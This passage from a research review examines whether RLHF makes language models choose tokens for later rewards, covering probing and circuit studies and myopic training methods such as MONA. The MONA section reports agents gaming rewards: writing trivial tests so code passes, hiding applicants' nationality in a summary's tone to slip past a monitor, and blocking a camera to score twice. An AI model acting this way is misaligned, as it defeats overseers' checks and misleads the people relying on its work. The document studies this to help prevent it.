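The energy is a rough measure, because adding the same number to all of a model's token scores changes the energy but none of the probabilities. The correlation also concerns where success is in doubt, not which probabilities training changed. Still, He and colleagues found that giving the reasoning tokens less weight in training helped. With PPO, the same model's success at Sokoban rose from 26.2% to 37.5%. Reasoning can affect the reward only through the commands that follow it, so non-myopic choice relies on this kind of credit, yet reducing it improved training. One plausible reason is that credit spread evenly over hundreds of reasoning tokens is mostly noise.

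The closest equivalent for RLHF to the Alibaba team's swaps is the experiment in which a DPO model wrote the opening of an answer and a supervised model finished it. Swapping single tokens between those two models, then scoring only the text after each swap, would show whether preference training favours tokens that lead to better-scored continuations.

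## What probes and circuit studies find inside models

A model that predicts how its answer will score and a model that has only learned a habit can choose the same tokens, so their output alone may not distinguish them. Researchers have looked instead at hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally. They have found good evidence that models represent words they have not yet written, and some evidence that models choose earlier words to fit those later ones. But base models, which have not had RLHF, do this too, so evidence that a model chooses tokens based on how later ones will be scored would have to involve the score.

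### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's hidden states. To test whether a model has chosen an animal for a story before writing it, a researcher can record the hidden states at the end of many prompts, let the model write the stories, and train a probe to predict each story's animal from the recorded states. If the probe does better than chance on new prompts, the states contain information about the animal.

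A model may not use the information about later tokens that a probe finds in it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model only needs a rule for adding two, which doesn't require a plan.

Many probing experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The prompt then determines the entire answer, and a large enough probe could predict the answer by repeating the model's computation. High accuracy is therefore informative only if the probe is much simpler than the model.

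An intervention changes a hidden state and lets the model continue from there. If erasing a supposed plan for "fox" removes the fox from the story, and erasing a similar amount of other information does not, the plan helped cause the fox to appear.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called, so the representation probably doesn't affect it. Backward planning is therefore the relevant condition for studying how later tokens affect the choice of earlier ones.

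### Reading a few tokens ahead

In an early study, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open base model, reveals about the tokens after the next one. In their example, the model reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and is about to write "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model then wrote "New York City".

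Ordinary prompts drew out little of this information about later tokens, so the researchers trained an artificial ten-token prompt to draw out more. With it, they recovered later tokens with just over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicted each token only from the one before it. The baseline matters because the researchers had already added "New" to the text when they tested for "York", so the previous token alone could have been enough to predict it.

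Later tokens were easiest to recover from the middle layers, and the immediate next token from the last layer. Accuracy for the token after next was 44% in names such as "New York", and later tokens could also be recovered outside such names. But accuracy depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token, rising from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably also made later tokens easier to recover.

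Pal and colleagues copied hidden states mainly to read them, although copying a state is also an intervention. The result shows that the state at "in" can lead a model to write "York" after "New", but not that the model chose "New" because "York" would follow. GPT-J had no preference training, so the result also shows that a hidden state can carry information about later tokens without RLHF.

### Predicting the whole answer from the prompt

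Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked how much a model's hidden states reveal about its whole answer before it writes anything. They trained probes to predict six properties:

- the length of the answer
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal introduced in a story
- the option chosen after a short explanation
- whether the chosen option was correct
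- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim matched the truth

The experiments used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. The probes beat random guessing on the four classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the actual figures. They also worked on prompts from a different dataset, though less accurately. The probes were small, and making them larger than 128 internal units did not improve them further, so they were probably not repeating the model's computation.

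Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but much of it could come from the prompt. A question about the importance of oceans calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, and a hard problem usually takes more steps than an easy one. A probe could predict length from the type of question even if the model had decided nothing about its answer. Random guessing is too weak a baseline to rule this out. A better baseline would be a probe on the hidden states of a different model that read the same prompts.

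Two other results weaken the case that the model can access its plan. When the researchers asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most tuned models' estimates had only a weak one. Probes for the animal and for correctness also became less accurate in the middle of the answer, then recovered near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model outlining the answer at the start, then writing more locally. They leave open whether the states they probed influence the answer.

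Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the original study, their probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. (F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.)

They then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If the probed information determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and most stories kept their original animal. The intervention changed only one position, so the model could still have used information stored earlier in the prompt. But the probes were applied to that same position,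 and the information they detected there had little effect on the story.

The stories also required little planning. In one, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

### How the horizon varies with the task

If models look ahead only when the task requires it, a single measure of how far they plan would be misleading. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

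I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information.

Hidden states are too large and detailed for this calculation, so the researchers trained a separate network to compress them into a limited set of codes. One code, A, summarised the model's computation on the text so far. Another, B, summarised the final-layer state from which the model chose a particular later token. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and divided each result by the largest in the same analysis, so the figures can be used to compare positions within one task, but not amounts of planning across tasks.

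Some of the small models, trained from scratch with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, learned an artificial grammar in which nearby tokens largely determine what can follow. In these models, information about later states fell quickly, to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. It declined similarly fast in a larger model with 300 million parameters.

Other models learned to find a path between two points in a network. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model had to write a path of four or six points, including both ends. On the shorter paths, the model's computation on the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

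Each network also had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with either correct path. When a model solved the problem by one correct path, the researchers compared how much its earlier computation revealed about the other correct path and about the decoy.

| Training | Path length | Information on unused path ÷ information on decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 points | 7.60 | 92% |
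| Several tokens | 4 points | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 points | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 points | 1.82 | 85% |

"Several tokens" refers to a training loss that scores predictions of several upcoming tokens at each position. This loss did not consistently change the horizon, but it improved accuracy on the longer paths.

All the ratios are above 1, so the models' states contained information about correct answers they did not write. A model that chose openings by their expected score would need something similar, because it would have to compare several possible continuations. But these models learned it by predicting correct paths, without any reward for a complete answer. The measurements are also correlations, since the researchers did not change the information about the unused path to see whether the model's choice changed.

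### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence that a later word shapes earlier ones comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models, completes a rhyming couplet. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and its limits.

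Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that stands in for part of the model's computation. It breaks that computation into features, most of which are inactive on any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as a word or a sound. Researchers can then map which features activate which others, and they call this map a circuit.

The prompt asked for a couplet and supplied its opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku could complete it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The experiment then had three parts:

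1. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features for possible rhyme words, including "rabbit".
2. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The middle of the line also changed, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
3. When they injected a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the context, Haiku could end the line with "green".

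Suppressing one feature before the line began changed the final word from "rabbit" to "habit" and the words leading up to it from "like a starving" to "a powerful". The change in the earlier words is the important result, because backward planning requires the model to choose words that lead naturally to the planned ending.

A model could learn to do this from verse alone. In the couplets people write, the middle of a line usually prepares for its rhyme, so a model that forecasts the rhyme will predict the middle better. Suppose a model expects "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. The word "like" appears in half the lines that end in "rabbit" and a tenth of those that end in "habit". The best forecast for "like" is then

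0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

If a researcher suppresses "rabbit" completely, the forecast falls to 0.10. Lindsey and colleagues observed this kind of change, and it doesn't involve a score.

Now suppose RLHF raises the probability of "rabbit" to 0.9 because readers prefer poems about rabbits. The probability of "like" rises to 0.46. That increase is non-myopic, but the circuit from "rabbit" to "like" does not change, so an experiment on the finished model would find the same circuit in either case. To detect non-myopic choice, researchers would have to explain why the "rabbit" feature became stronger, which the rhyme experiment did not address.

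Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model whose parameters are not public. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku, but they can look for the same behaviour in open models.

### Do smaller open models plan?

Two studies published in 2026 tried this and reached different conclusions. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with sentences where a function word must agree with a later content word.

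| Example | Earlier word | Planned word | Result on the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an" | "accountant" | Two smallest models always wrote "a"; the 14B model gave "an" in over 80% of cases that needed it |
| "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "is" | "1" | Poor below 8B; perfect from 8B |
| A Spanish description of an octopus | "el" | "pulpo" | No model gave "la" in more than 60% of cases that needed it |

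The small models' failures weren't a matter of arithmetic. They could work out that one dog remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and increased the activity of features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them by five where the model had failed made "an" much more likely. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had little effect. Neither change to the planning features had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

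The effect might have come from a simple association between "accountant" and "an" in the model's output layer. To check, the researchers changed the planning features while holding fixed the features that these normally influence. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through intermediate steps. This is stronger evidence of planning than the zoo prompts at the start of the report, because the researchers identified the planned word and changed it.

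The same models showed much less planning in couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, but their circuits suggested that they wrote most of the second line without reference to the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused the models to attend back to the last word of the first line, retrieve its sound and choose a matching word.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influenced the final word. They then removed the final word from both the new line and the original and compared what remained. With the new rhyme features still in place, the model was equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme. The new line therefore did not lead up to that rhyme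 any better than the original did, which is evidence against strong backward planning.

The researchers did find signs of planning over two or three words. Some features for "night" became active early enough to produce the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during ordinary stories, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes adapted the preceding words to fit. But only about 10% of its outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and showed this adaptation.

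Maar and colleagues reported planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with both base and tuned versions of all but one. They used a steering vector instead of transcoders. To compute it, they averaged the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound and subtracted the average for another sound. They then added the vector at a single position as the model wrote.

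In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. Steering also changed the middle of the line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second line, then having the model supply a new last word. If the rest of the second line had prepared for a particular rhyme, the new word should have that rhyme more often than chance. It did in every model. They conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters, the smallest size they tested, can plan, and say that earlier work had found planning only in larger models.

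Subject matter could explain part of this result. Lines that end in "night" or "light" probably mention stars and lamps more often than lines that end in "king" or "ring". A second line about stars would then lead the model to "night" even if it had not planned the rhyme. The steering vector has the same weakness, because an average over lines that end in "-ight" may capture their subjects as well as their sound. A better test would use first lines on the same subjects for every rhyme.

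Hanna and Ameisen's test may err in the other direction. Their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the replacement could have been too weak to change the middle of the line. In both studies, changing a state at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, and larger models generally rhymed better. The results differ on how much small models prepare for the rhyme, and neither test settles the question.

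The largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits only in models of up to 14 billion because no suitable transcoders existed for larger open models. If planning continues to grow with size, the leading chat models probably plan more than these do. This is an extrapolation, and it covers only whether models plan later words, not whether they consider how those words will be scored.

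### Does tuning add planning?

If RLHF taught models to look ahead, tuned models should plan more than their base versions. Three of these studies allow some comparison:

| Study | Better in tuned models | Better in base models |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Predicting properties of the answer with probes, especially length and number of steps | – |
| Maar and colleagues | Rhyming | – |
| Hanna and Ameisen | "Is" or "are" | "A" or "an", slightly |

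Dong and colleagues gave tuned models a direct instruction and base models worked examples, so the difference in probe accuracy between the two could come from the prompts. Tuned models also write more uniform answers, which are easier to predict. The probe that Li and colleagues used on Llama 2 had this second problem too.

In the article task, the base versions of Qwen-3 correctly produced "an" more often than the tuned versions at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the mixed results to training data, because descriptions of professions resemble pretraining text, while counting problems resemble the mathematics used in tuning. This would explain both results without assuming that tuning adds a general ability to plan.

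They also think models learn to plan separately for each task, depending on how much doing so reduces the loss. A model may plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" but not when writing couplets, because articles are far more common. If so, training on next-token prediction is enough to produce the circuits they found.

Reinforcement learning might still strengthen a model's planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is given the correct "an" and continues from that. When a model writes its own text, it has to continue from "a", so it either produces "a accountant" or changes its answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own output may therefore encourage planning more than pretraining does. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and none of the comparisons between base and tuned models separates the effects of reinforcement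 learning from those of supervised tuning.

### Looking for an internal estimate of reward

An internal estimate of reward would be a hidden state that tracks how well the rest of the answer is likely to score. It would be evidence that RLHF trains models to choose tokens by forecasting how later ones will score only if editing that state changed the current token, and if the state appeared or grew stronger during RLHF.

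None of the studies in this section looked for an internal estimate of how later tokens will be scored. Dong and colleagues came closest, with a probe trained to predict whether a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. When training uses checkable answers, correctness is the reward, so this probe predicts something close to a score before the model begins to write.

The probe result does not show that RLHF-trained models choose tokens with an eye to how later tokens will be scored. The probe also worked on base models, so the information it detected can be present without reinforcement learning. The researchers did not change that information to see whether the answer changed, and it may be only an estimate of how hard the question is.

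An estimate of a prompt's difficulty cannot guide the choice between two tokens, because it is the same whichever token the model chooses. In the earlier example with openings A and B and a KL weight of 0.5, the value of future reward was 0.64 before the opening, 0.41 after A and 0.95 after B. A probe on the prompt could at best recover the 0.64, but the preference for B depends on the difference between 0.41 and 0.95. To recover that difference, a probe would have to distinguish between continuations of the same prompt.

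PPO's value function estimates the reward a partial response will eventually receive, but it is usually a separate component that developers discard after training. Its accuracy doesn't show that the language model contains a similar estimate. The values that Rafailov and colleagues derived from token probabilities don't show this either, because the same calculation produces such values for any base model.

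Researchers could look for the estimate by combining probes with the sampling test described earlier, which gives an average of exp(R/b) for each candidate token. A probe would learn to predict that average from the hidden state after the token. Running it on the same text in the reference model and the RLHF-trained model would show whether RLHF had made the information easier to read.

The probe might still detect only the content that the reward model likes, rather than an estimate of the score. To tell these apart, a developer could train one model on two opposite scores, with a tag at the start of the prompt to indicate which applies. Mentioning a tiger would gain points under one tag and lose them under the other. When the model is about to mention a tiger, the probe's reading would reverse between tags if it detects an estimate of the score, but stay the same if it detects only the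 coming content.

The last step would be to copy the candidate estimate from a prompt with one tag into the same prompt with the other. If the estimate influences the choice, the model should shift towards the article, "a" or "an", that leads to the newly favoured animal. A stored preference for the word "a" could produce the same shift, so some prompts should call for "an Indian tiger" instead of "a tiger". On those prompts, a model that used the estimate would switch to "an", while one with only the stored preference would still favour "a".

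## What happens when the training signal is cut short

Editing a trained model's hidden states can show what those states do, but not which part of the training signal produced them. To find that out, researchers can train two versions of a model and, in one, stop later losses or rewards from influencing earlier steps. They have done this in pretraining by blocking the signal between positions in a text, and in reinforcement learning by blocking it between whole outputs.

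### Training each position only for its own prediction

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for why a transformer's hidden states contain information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which training leads the model to compute features because they will be useful later. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later, so they would be present even if training didn't encourage the model to prepare for later tokens.

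A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but the effect of each use can be worked out separately. For a text with three positions, the gradient has six parts:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | own loss | later loss | later loss |
| Computation at position 2 | none | own loss | later loss |
| Computation at position 3 | none | none | own loss |

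Ordinary training adds up all six parts. The three marked "later loss" are the off-diagonal gradient terms, which encourage pre-caching. Myopic training removes them. Later positions can still read the hidden states of earlier ones, but the training software treats those states as fixed inputs, so a poor prediction at position 3 no longer changes what the model learns to compute at position 1.

The "myopia gap" is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. If the gap is small, a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a myopic solution when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and meets some further conditions. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so in practice researchers estimate the gap by training one model each way.

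### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparing for later outputs should help the model. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a marker z, which is 1 with probability p. The correct output is x when z is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when z is 1.

The sine of the current number is never needed for the current output. An ordinary two-layer model can still compute the sine when the number arrives, store it, and add up ten stored values when a marker signals that the sum is needed. Training gives a myopic model no incentive to store the sine, so the model would have to compute ten sines at once in its second layer.

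| p | Ordinary model's loss ÷ p | Myopic model's loss ÷ p | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | about 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | about 61 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | about 340 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | about 170 |

At p = 1, the myopic model's loss was 1.26, the same as if it had always answered zero, so the myopic model had learned nothing useful. The ordinary model did well even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's first layer. The probes couldn't have calculated it from x, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated.

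Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

Wu and colleagues also tried padding numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. Predicting another zero takes almost no work, so the model can work on the multiplication at those positions. Padding to ten digits instead of five made the ordinary model more accurate. The myopic model got worse, and its accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. They suggest that it didn't learn to use the extra positions and had more trouble finding the relevant digits in a longer input.

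### How much ordinary text requires it

Pre-caching mattered much less when Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on web text, in sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Compared with the model that sees no earlier tokens, the ordinary model lowers the loss by 2.05 and the myopic model by 1.93, a myopia gap of 0.12. The myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation for models of this size. It does slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it can use all its computation to predict the next token, but falls behind as the text gets longer.

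The locally myopic model reads earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model and learns only to predict its own next token. It benefits from the ordinary model's preparation for later tokens without doing any itself. Its advantage of 0.02 is an estimate of how much accuracy the ordinary model sacrifices on the present token to help predict later ones. Limited capacity forces such a trade in Caspar Oesterheld's toy model, but in this GPT-2 the sacrifice seems very small.

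The gap between models trained with and without the off-diagonal terms may be larger in bigger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models, a family of open base models, both ways, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap grew with size.

These runs are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 ones because they started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary pretraining. The myopic versions began with whatever pre-caching the checkpoints contained, so the gap also depends on how much of that pre-caching further training on 10 million short sequences could remove. A myopic model trained from scratch might do worse. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which excludes any preparation that helps hundreds of tokens later.

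*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal runs at the AI company Conjecture with four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with training settings tuned separately for each architecture. The myopic models performed only slightly worse at 117 million parameters, but the gap widened as the models grew. The post gives no figures and cautions against treating the runs as strong evidence. Still, the findings are consistent with the GPT-2 result at nearly the same size and with the direction of the Pythia result.

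All of these models are far smaller than those behind current chat assistants. If the trend continued, pre-caching would be important in the larger models, but neither set of runs shows how fast the gap grows beyond 2.8 billion parameters.

### Why the myopia gap doesn't measure token choice

Myopic training blocks only the training signal that passes from later tokens back to earlier ones through hidden states. In RLHF, the policy gradient also uses later scores to adjust the probabilities of earlier tokens directly.

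That second route would still work under myopic training. In the earlier example with openings A and B, answers that open with B score 0.49 above the baseline on average. This raises the log-probability of B through the computation at B's own position, which is an "own loss" term in the table above, so the model would still learn to favour B if a developer removed every off-diagonal term. A developer could also stop the ending's score from reaching the opening token while leaving pre-caching intact.

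Wu and colleagues' language experiments used only existing text, so a model's choice of token could not change what came next. A large myopia gap therefore shows that a model prepares information for later predictions, not that it chooses tokens to improve the scores of later ones.

### Blocking rewards between outputs

Google DeepMind's *MONA* cuts the other route, though between whole outputs instead of tokens. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise

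reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

while a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward for this step + approval for this step

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later, made without observing what the step led to. Leaving out later rewards is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 between steps.

The researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its developers would not want. They compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. Two of these had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google chat model. In both, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards for the same outputs, and the only difference was whether the reward for the second output also trained the first.

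In the programming environment, the model wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not thoroughness. The code earned a reward for each test it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly, because otherwise it would have had little to learn.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing tests that made the second step, writing the code, trivial. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The MONA agent received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on independent tests.

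In the loan environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

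The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". With only the nationality changed to English, the summary said that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities across the data greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but had no effect on the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, so it lost only the reward that depended on nationality.

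The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, which lets it get both boxes into the hole and score twice. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while one trained with MONA learned to push in a single box and so scored only once.

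MONA could also remove the habit from an agent that already had it. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA changed its behaviour to pushing in one box. This took about as many steps as teaching that behaviour from scratch.

### What this shows about ordinary reinforcement learning

The loan summaries are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to choose words for a later reward. The monitor scored only references to nationality, so a gloomy tone brought no reward in the summary itself and could increase reward only through the decision that followed. Both agents started from the same model and worked on the same applications, so association and imitation can't explain the difference between the agents.

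The researchers also tested whether the ordinary agent's summaries and decisions had adapted to each other, by giving its summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash. Early in training, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much as the agent's own, because the agent was exploiting the way an untrained model already reacts to tone. Later, the agent's own decisions earned considerably more, which suggests that it had learned to write and read the signal together. But MONA's agent also outperformed the frozen model, because it had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries, so outperforming the frozen model doesn't by itself prove coordination.

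This evidence doesn't show whether the model predicts later reward while generating text. It may instead follow a rule, such as "write warmly about Welsh applicants", that it learned because the rule led to higher reward in training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find such strategies. In one environment, which the researchers left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had the higher spending limit in half of them, so both could have profited by taking turns to win at a very low price. The agents sometimes tried this, and some signalled their limits through their opening bids. But they eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to the more complicated training set-up.

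### Steps and tokens

A step in the two language-model environments is a complete output of up to 4,096 tokens. MONA training credits every token in a step with the reward for the whole output, as ordinary RLHF does. For example, the first word of a loan summary gets credit for the last sentence of the summary, but not for the loan decision.

MONA therefore doesn't make token choice myopic. Its developers say it can't prevent a chat model from flattering users within a single reply, because that takes only one step. It would also change nothing in RLHF on single replies, because there is no later step.

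The comparison still bears on RLHF. The summary and the decision belong to one episode, and ordinary training credits the summary with the reward for the decision. RLHF assigns the same kind of credit within an answer. If this credit can change the tone of a summary, it can presumably change the opening of an answer too, though the incentive may be far weaker with a preference score for an ordinary reply than in a task built around a hidden shortcut. The rewards in these environments also came from automated judges and fixed rules, not from a model of human preferences.

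### When the approval contains the outcome

Blocking later rewards has little effect if the immediate score already includes them. An experiment in the loan environment showed this by replacing the overseer's approval with the result of a trial run. A frozen model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though training was still myopic.

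The same happens in the A/B example if an overseer finishes each answer many times and uses the average score as approval. A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.9, so an agent that maximises approval one token at a time learns to choose B. *MONA* proves more generally that if approval equals the true value of continuing in the best possible way, a myopic agent learns the best strategy for the whole task. Approval based on an overseer's own judgement is safer because it rewards only plans whose purpose the overseer understands.

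That restriction also limits performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. MONA's developers don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring can still catch most reward hacking.

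The horizon can be longer than one step, and in Camera Dropbox the researchers varied how many future steps counted. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common, but when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

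Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer is a learned model. Heath confirmed the published contrast between ordinary training and MONA using the data released with *MONA*, not a new training run. Ordinary training with PPO led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

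Heath then trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer trick with the camera.

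### Changing the discount factor

With a discount factor below 1, a token gets less credit for a score the later that score comes. If RLHF-trained models favour certain opening tokens because of how the rest of the answer scores, that preference should shrink as the discount factor falls.

Suppose the endings after A and B are frozen and all 100 tokens long, and the KL penalty on the opening has weight 0.5. Without discounting, training shifts the log-odds towards B by 1.4, and B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.63. With a discount factor of 0.99, the score counts at the opening for only 37% of its full value, so the shift falls to 0.51 and B's probability reaches 0.42. With a factor of 0.95, the shift is less than 0.01. A researcher who found this pattern in a real model would have strong evidence that later scores caused the preference.

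Developers have had little reason to run the comparison, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers rarely explore discount factors other than 1. People interested in lower values mostly want shorter answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, suggests that reasoning models may need discounting because they can write long answers even to simple problems. When the only reward arrives at the end, discounting makes it worth less the longer the answer is.

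*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this with GRPO and checkable answers. On average, models trained with discounting were as accurate as those trained without it and wrote shorter answers. In further runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, lower discount factors reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy. The study measured length and accuracy, not which tokens the models chose early on.

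The effect on length would also complicate any test of early tokens. Suppose a good ending takes 20 tokens after A but 200 after B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average discounted score is 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B, so training would now favour A. A researcher might conclude that the model is short-sighted because it no longer prefers B, when it had learned to favour the opening whose rewards come sooner. Keeping all answers the same length would avoid the problem.

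The closest result on word choice comes from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a version of PPO that allowed a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. When they lowered the factor for correct answers, the model switched approaches more often, as measured by its use of "alternatively". It gave up quickly on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer, and its performance fell.

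They suggest that only the tokens shortly before the answer got much credit, so training undervalued the intermediate steps that made the answer possible. On this reading, full credit teaches a model to stay with an approach because of where it leads, which is non-myopic choice. The experiment is useful because it changed how far back the reward reached and found a difference in the text. But the reward came from a rule that depended on both the answer's correctness and its length, and the count covered all of the reasoning, not just its opening.

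### Scoring tokens one at a time

Scoring each token instead of the whole answer doesn't by itself make training myopic. With a discount factor of 1, the first token still gets credit for the sum of all the scores that follow. If a reward model gives an ending 1 point in total, the opening gets the same credit whether the point arrives at the last token or in fifty small parts. *MONA* found the equivalent with steps. Its ordinary agents learned to hack even though each of their two outputs was scored separately.

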